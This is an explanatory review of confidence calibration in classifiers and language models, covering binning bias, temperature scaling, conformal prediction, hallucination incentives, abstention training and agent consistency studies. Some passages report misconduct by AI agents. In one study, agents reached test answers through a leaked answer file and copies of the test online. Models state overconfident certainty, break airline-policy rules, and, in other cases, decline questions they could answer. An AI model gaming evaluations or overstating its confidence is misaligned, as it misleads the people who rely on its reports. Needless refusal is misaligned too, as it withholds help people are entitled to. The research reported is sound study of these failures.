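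Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. The company reports that it reduced ECE in 86.0% of more than 120 models on one internal platform. That figure measures overall calibration, so it doesn't show how much calibration improved for particular groups. Neither approach can protect a group that the recorded features don't distinguish, such as rare tumours that a dataset labels only as "cancer".

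### How bins and small samples distort the result

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a system gives half its answers at 80% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives the other half at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right. If the two halves fall in separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points in each. If they share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

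Narrow bins, by contrast, tend to inflate the ECE, because accuracy in a bin with few answers varies by chance and the ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as error, whichever direction it goes. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten answers at 80% confidence, the expected gap is about 0.10. With 1,000 answers, it is about 0.01.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this distortion in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating systems with known calibration. They used a version of calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They needed more than 10,000 test cases to detect a miscalibration of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate results than the usual bins of equal width.

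The bias can also change which system or correction looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways to correct the confidence of ten image classifiers. They identified the best one for three classifiers with the standard measure and for seven with their improved measure. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the more accurate models in one family looked either better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived how many bins to use to keep the bias low.

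Tax and colleagues use a measure without bins. It sorts the answers by confidence and finds the stretch where the number of right answers differs most from the number predicted by the stated confidence. If answers with the same confidence are grouped, the first system's worst stretch is its 100 answers at 90%, which include 20 fewer right answers than predicted. Dividing 20 by the total of 200 answers again gives 0.10.

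Dividing this by the random variation expected from a calibrated system gives about 3.5. For large samples from calibrated systems, this ratio averages about 1.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, though 200 answers are too few to estimate its size precisely.

### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers reported that neural networks were typically well calibrated on tasks with two categories. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this no longer held for newer, more accurate networks. They compared LeNet, a small, older network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

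The training process may explain this overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence in them. A large network can keep doing this until its confidence on the training data far exceeds its accuracy on new data. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

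Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities. The scores 4, 1 and 0 from the tumour example give the top category a probability of 94%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls to 74%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled examples. Dividing by T keeps the categories in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

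| Network and data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Text network, 20 News articles | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Text network, Reuters articles | 0.85% | 0.91% |

A single temperature works well when a system is overconfident at every confidence level, but it would not fully correct the first system in the example above. If each question had two possible answers, a temperature of 2.6 would lower 90% to the correct 70%, but it would also lower the 60%, which was already correct, to 54%. On such questions, temperature scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the AUROC.

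Minderer and colleagues later tested 180 image models and found that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated, including Vision Transformers, which use the same basic design as most language models. These models kept an advantage after temperature scaling. The amount of training data didn't explain their better calibration, since a 300-fold increase had no consistent effect in another family of models. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the networks' design is the reason.

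### Calibration on changed data

Developers choose the temperature using data similar to the test set. If the inputs later change and accuracy falls, the temperature stays the same, and confidence may not fall by as much as accuracy does, or may fall by more.

Ovadia and colleagues tested this by distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They compared an uncorrected network, the same kind of network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table shows the median and upper quartile of ECE across all the distorted versions. The worst quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

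| | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still improved calibration on the photographs, but calibration errors became large under strong distortion. On ad-click data, it made calibration worse. When the researchers randomly replaced some input values, the median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it.

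Ensembles probably do better because separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues' fifty copies did on pixelated photographs. If one network gives "cat" 95% and another gives "dog" 95%, averaging them gives each label about 50%. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but running five takes about five times as much computation as running one. Corso and colleagues also found that ensembles improved their combined reliability score.

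Calibration worsened more slowly under distortion in the best models that Minderer and colleagues tested, and it generally worsened less in larger models than in smaller ones. Models that were well calibrated on ordinary photographs also tended to be well calibrated on several collections of unusual ones. Ovadia and colleagues found no such link when they compared correction methods, so good calibration on the test set may be more useful for choosing between models than for choosing between ways to correct one.

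### Answering only above a threshold

The simplest use of confidence is selective answering, in which the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate among the remaining answers.

How much abstaining at low confidence lowers the error rate depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. After multicalibration, the system with easy and hard cases states 95% confidence on the easy ones and 65% on the hard ones. If it answers everything, its error rate is 20%. If it answers only when its confidence is above 90%, its coverage falls to 50% and its error rate to 5%. With a threshold of 80%, the first system in this section also falls to 50% coverage, but its error rate only drops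 from 35% to 30%. The system that always states 65% can only answer everything or nothing.

Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and human review costs $20. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $100, so the system should answer only when p is above 80%. The first system's 100 answers at 90% confidence pass this test, but 30 are wrong and cost $3,000, whereas reviewing all 100 would have cost $2,000.

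Better calibration doesn't always make up for lower accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an expected calibration error 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had a lower overall cost at every review cost they tested, as long as the models sent no more than 70% of cases for review.

A confidence threshold can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method they tested, fewer than 65% of the answers given at 90% confidence or more were right. Accuracy on the ten known classes had been about 80% without any threshold.

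### Several possible answers instead of one

Minderer and colleagues list conformal prediction as an alternative to the ECE. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and needs labelled cases that the model did not train on.

For each of 99 such cases, a program computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for each new case contains every answer with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

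For the tumour image with probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%, the set contains only the first type. For the image with 40%, 33% and 27%, it contains all three, so a doctor can see that the model has not ruled out any of them.

The guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. The same guarantee holds for a poor model, but the sets have to be larger.

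This reasoning fails if the new cases come from a different source. Even if they come from the same source, the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 95% of patients have a common condition and 5% a rare one. The sets could contain the right answer for 92% of the common cases and only 52% of the rare ones, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets of each size, so sets with a single answer may be right less than 90% of the time.

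A developer who knows the groups can run the procedure separately for each one, which gives every group its own guarantee. This is less useful for small groups, because with fewer than nine labelled cases from a group, the procedure can meet a 90% guarantee only by putting every possible answer in every set.

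## How well do language models express uncertainty?

A classifier computes a confidence score along with its answer, but a language model's written answer, such as "The bridge opened in 1932", comes without one. Researchers have five main ways to obtain a score, and these can give very different results for the same answer.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in option B. This takes no extra computation, but the developer has to disclose the probabilities, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often withhold them. In free text, the probabilities also depend on wording. If a model gives 50% to an answer that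 starts "1932" and 40% to one that starts "In 1932", it gives 90% to the same year, but neither figure shows this on its own.

When a chatbot is asked for its confidence as a percentage, it generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number may depend on the wording of the request or on patterns learned in training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, give near-maximum confidence ratings more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. Token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than these ratings do.

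Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong, so a user who compared them could have seen that the model was unreliable on this question. But when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten attempts gave 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, so the model gave the same wrong answer at least five times. Repeating questions also takes more computation, and when a question has several right answers, a model's answers can differ even if it isn't uncertain.

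A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model's answer is right from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A probe needs labelled examples and can fail on unfamiliar questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work by Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence point in unrelated directions. A probe may therefore detect likely errors that are not reflected in the model's stated confidence.

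Hedging words such as "probably" fit naturally into a reply, and reading them requires no special access to the model. But they have no fixed numerical meaning, so an evaluator must first decide how often claims marked "probably" should be correct.

### What training does to the probabilities

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token. The loss for each token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the answer to some kind of question is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, and nothing distinguishes the cases, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. Pre-training therefore favours calibrated probabilities.

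Later training can make a language model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right, but they matched much less well afterwards.

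Training a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can make its probabilities overconfident. Suppose that, for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right 30% of the time. A model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always gives A is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of giving A towards 100%, although the chance that A is right remains 70%.

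Many developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions are used as the reward in training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

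The GPT-4 plot covers one model and one source of confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites 2023 research on models trained on human feedback. The confidence percentages these models stated could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but were still too high.

### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information, with 15 wordings of each. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which covered refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

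Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The average score rises by half, but the number of wrong answers doubles. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Errors became more common as questions got harder, but in most models avoidance did not.

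Older models were less cautious than their avoidance suggests, since much of it was text that made no sense as an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that newer models avoided answering less often, but when they did, they were more likely to admit ignorance. Still, users can spot a nonsensical reply more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

The study left out models that use tools or write long reasoning before they answer. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples don't show how common a fault is. Stronger evidence comes from the medical questions described earlier, where GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image and GPT-5 usually guessed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built on unanswerable questions, where training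 models to reason could make them worse at declining to answer.

The trend isn't uniform, since GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at declining to prove the MathArena team's false statements. But this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 abstains more on ordinary factual questions.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues explain in two steps why language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods. The first step concerns pre-training. Writing a true statement is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, because any model that writes text can also serve as a classifier: count a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper derives a lower limit on how often a pre-trained model produces errors:

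error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pre-training tends to make small. If the training text never mentions a person, the classifier can't tell their birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so it does no better than chance and its error rate is 50%. The second term is under 1%, so if δ is small, the model will nearly always state a wrong date. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its δ would be large because its output would be very different from the training text. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

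Later training could teach the model to abstain, but it often doesn't, because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit at most. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train the model to guess.

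To change the incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
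|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

On 100 questions where a model has a 30% chance of answering each correctly, always guessing scores about 30 points under the usual grading, and always abstaining scores 0. If each wrong answer loses one point, always guessing scores about −40. (The paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

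The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the problem grading causes. Developers can train on a different reward from the one public tests use. The companies behind the models in *ConfidenceBench* compete on many of the same tests, yet their models differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their results. Training on human preferences would also favour confident wording, even if every test penalised errors.

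A penalty also works only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that puts its chance at 80% when it is really 30% will still guess under a three-point penalty. An instruction alone may not be enough either, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues would attribute this to training that keeps models in "test-taking" mode.

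No single threshold suits every use. A guess with a 30% chance of being right may be welcome to someone trying to remember a film title, but not to a pharmacist checking a dose. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so they want each question to state its threshold. They also reject the claim that hallucination is unavoidable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, though not very useful as a chatbot, would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer.

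### Training models to abstain

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training in which a model earns 1 point for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Before this training, the small model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong.

| Questions | Abstained after training | Right when it answered, before | Right when it answered, after |
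|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 55.2% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.5% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

The trained model also withholds some right answers. Suppose the original model attempts 940 of 1,000 PopQA questions and gets about 210 right and 730 wrong, while the trained model attempts 448 and gets about 180 right and 268 wrong. Users then lose about 30 right answers and avoid about 462 wrong ones. This loss is consistent with the paper's statement that overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Users are better off with the trained model if a wrong answer does at least a fifteenth as much harm as a right one does good. The trained model was still wrong on most of the PopQA questions it attempted.

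With this reward alone, the best strategy would be to abstain every time, because "I don't know" always earns the full point. Developers can discourage this by giving abstention a smaller reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

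Instructions can have a similar effect and a similar drawback. In a 50-question test described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o, when told to abstain if unsure, never answered a question it should have declined. But it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered from the material provided.

Teaching a model to state an accurate percentage may be harder than teaching it to abstain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train the small model Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often its repeated answers agreed. The preregistered version failed, and the researchers got the method to work only by changing it after seeing the results.

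### Has confidence improved?

Calibration has improved since early 2025, but much less on very hard questions than the headline figures suggest. *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), contains 2,500 difficult academic questions, and models must state their confidence in each answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test reports calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. When the test came out, models had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. By autumn 2026, the errors reported for models in the top ten ranged from 20 to 57 points. Wikipedia's article on the test lists Scale's figures for several models as of May 2026.

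| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |

Higher accuracy may explain much of this improvement. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 82 points if 8% of its answers are right, but 45 points if 45% are right. A model's average confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its calibration error. This limit is 87% for GLM 4.5 and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures don't show that the newer model states lower confidence. By contrast, the model in second place on the autumn leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points, so its average confidence is at most 66.5%.

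The test also exaggerates overconfidence, at least for older models, because it includes only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test made up of those 200, it would show 80% confidence and get no answers right. Errors in the answer key add to the exaggeration. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to another version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale ranks models by accuracy alone, so reducing a model's calibration error does not improve its rank.

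The best models express uncertainty fairly well on easier questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words in famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. It would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

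Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367), although it was newer than several of the others. Within each generation, the larger model did better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, so a moderate amount of reasoning seems to help, regardless of how reasoning training affects abstention. In *GRACE* (2025), an earlier test that revealed clues one at a time, top human quiz teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models.

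Models from different developers also differ widely in calibration on questions about documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, so users have little basis for choosing which ones to check. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

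Calibration was much worse when a model had to predict its own success on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. Attempting only the 26 conjectures to which the model gave at least 70% would have produced six of the nine successes, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. By contrast, Princeton's findings on agents, described earlier, show more progress in calibration than in discrimination.

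### Thirty-seven irrelevant words

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether an irrelevant passage would mislead models without any outward sign. He wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one verifiable answer, and added to each a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request to explain the answer.

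| When asked for an explanation | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Repeatability across five attempts | 0.878 | 0.869 |
| Answer follows from the written reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Thirty-seven of the 38 models became less accurate, but average repeatability hardly changed. Repeatability is 1 if a model gives the same answer all five times and falls by 0.2 each time the answer changes. Models that reason by default became slightly less repeatable (down 0.015), while those with no reasoning mode became slightly more repeatable (up about 0.017). For the second group, agreement between attempts would have given no warning of the drop in accuracy. All the attempts used the setting that minimises random variation, so a method that deliberately samples varied answers might have detected more doubt.

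In a separate request, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. Despite the paper's title, he didn't ask how confident they were in their answers. The models rated problems with the passage 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.071). The experiment shows that difficulty ratings didn't rise when accuracy fell, but it doesn't establish that stated confidence rose, because a model can rate a problem as easy and still report low confidence in its answer.

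The ratings were a weak guide even without the passage. Models solved about 67% of the problems in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% in the next and 38% in the hardest. The passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest, which suggests that a person who checks only the problems a model rates as hard will miss many of the errors the passage causes. The drop was smaller in the hardest quarter partly because models had never solved many of those problems, so the passage could not make those results worse.

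### What readers make of confident wording

A model's confidence helps readers only if they can tell how confident it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared GPT-3.5's confidence in its answers with how confident people were in those answers when they read its explanations.

| Whose confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 0.104 | 0.751 |
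| Readers of its usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| Readers of explanations worded to match its confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 |

The usual explanations made readers overconfident and hid much of the model's information about its likely errors. Rewording them to reflect the model's confidence recovered most of that information. Readers of explanations from PaLM 2, a Google model, were also less well calibrated than the model itself (0.291 against 0.154).

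Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were right, and participants often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. They caught errors fairly reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because they could check those answers themselves. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might catch more errors in their own fields.

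Making a model's wording match its confidence can't correct overconfidence. If a developer did this for GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about documents, nearly all the answers would still sound certain, including most of the wrong ones.

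## What does a record of success prove about the next attempt?

A user who can't trust a system's stated confidence can still judge it by its record. An assistant that has booked forty trips correctly will probably book the next one correctly. The probability depends on the number of attempts in the record, how much the results vary when the system repeats a task, and whether the next task resembles the earlier ones.

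### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. The chance that all k tries succeed is p^k, written pass^k. These are the values for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

| Tries | At least one success | All succeed |
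|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 2.8% |

A developer who demonstrates an agent by showing the best of five attempts will nearly always have a success to show, but a company that lets the same agent handle five refunds a day without supervision will have an error-free day only about one day in six.

The table assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. For an agent that always fails on the same tasks, like the predictable system described earlier, both columns would stay at 70%. An agent that averages 70% could therefore solve anywhere from 16.8% to 70% of its tasks on all five attempts, and only repeated runs can show where it falls in that range.

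### Why identical runs differ

A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request produces the same text every time.

In practice, running a language model twice on the same input often doesn't give the same result, because computers round numbers, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps many more digits, but a language model performs billions of these operations. Their order can change with how the hardware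 schedules the work and how many other users' requests the server processes at the same time.

These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. For an agent, a different word in a search query can lead to different web pages and then to a different answer. Websites can also change between runs.

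### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran the models as agents on two public tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent passes a task only if the booking database ends in the correct state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

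Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In further runs, the test software triggered faults such as timeouts in 20% of the agent's tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

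A task's outcome consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula wrongly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result until four outside readers pointed out the error.

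OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With five runs per task, that consistency means GPT-5.5 passed some runs and failed others on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks. An agent with the same 79.5% chance of passing each task would have had a consistency of only about 0.48, so most of GPT-5.5's results were repeatable.

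Results varied more on GAIA. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists outcome consistency between 0.52 and 0.72 for 12 agents. A score of 0.52 means that the agent passed some runs and failed others on between half and three quarters of the tasks, depending on how evenly the passes and failures were split. Even at 0.72, this happened on at least 29% of tasks. GPT-5.5's overall consistency, which also counts how much its actions and costs varied, was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA (Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*). Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks are easier to repeat because the tasks are more structured, but they allow for other explanations.

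An agent can get a high consistency score by failing consistently. The agent that scored 0.72 on GAIA had an accuracy of only 20.0%, so most of its consistency came from failures. The study also found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs vary more. But the formula also gives higher scores to agents whose accuracy is far from 50%. An agent with a 20% chance of success on every task would average about 0.49 over five runs, while one with a 62% chance would average about 0.25. Some of the smaller models' apparent advantage may come from this.

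The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Their use of computing resources also varied from run to run, especially on GAIA. Even when every run succeeds, this variation matters to a company that has to budget for an agent or audit how it reached a decision.

### Rewording, faults and confidence

Agents differ most in their sensitivity to rewording. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and cap the ratio at 1. In Princeton's tracker, which combines τ-bench and GAIA, the agents' ratios range from 0.76 to 0.96. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on τ-bench. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search. The airline tools in τ-bench leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong.

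Most agents handled the triggered faults well, but the test may have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) left the agent with a fault to handle. The study also didn't include larger changes, such as a new version of a tool's interface.

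Calibration improved most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The τ-bench improvement started from a low level, since using most models' confidence there to choose which tasks to pass to a person worked no better than chance.

GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench show that good average calibration can be worth little. The model scored 0.844 on Princeton's version of the Brier score, which is 1 minus the usual value, so higher is better. It would have scored 0.837 by stating 79.5% confidence on every task.

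Newer models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. This part of the study used GPT-4o as the judge, and GPT-4o can make mistakes too.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Faulty answer keys can make an agent look less reliable than it is. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 clean ones, accuracy was significantly higher on the clean set, and calibration improved for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, probably because the same behaviour fails every time against a wrong key.

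The opposite error also occurred. While checking their software, the researchers found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in several ways. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the test. File names also revealed which test it was. For the final version, the researchers closed these routes and fixed faults that had hindered agents, including a missing component that made them fail every task with an Excel file.

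Rabanser and colleagues also note that the two tests they used cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one harness per test. They add that running agents at temperature zero removes a major source of variation, so an agent that needs a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy may be less consistent than these results suggest.

### Would better models make reliability redundant?

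The final version of the study covers 24 months of releases, and reliability still improved much less than accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. One objection is that developers could fix this by concentrating on accuracy, since a model that is always right is also consistent, and is perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence.

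Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it and that researchers will keep writing harder tests as models improve. As long as agents make errors, accuracy alone can't show whether a system is predictable or erratic.

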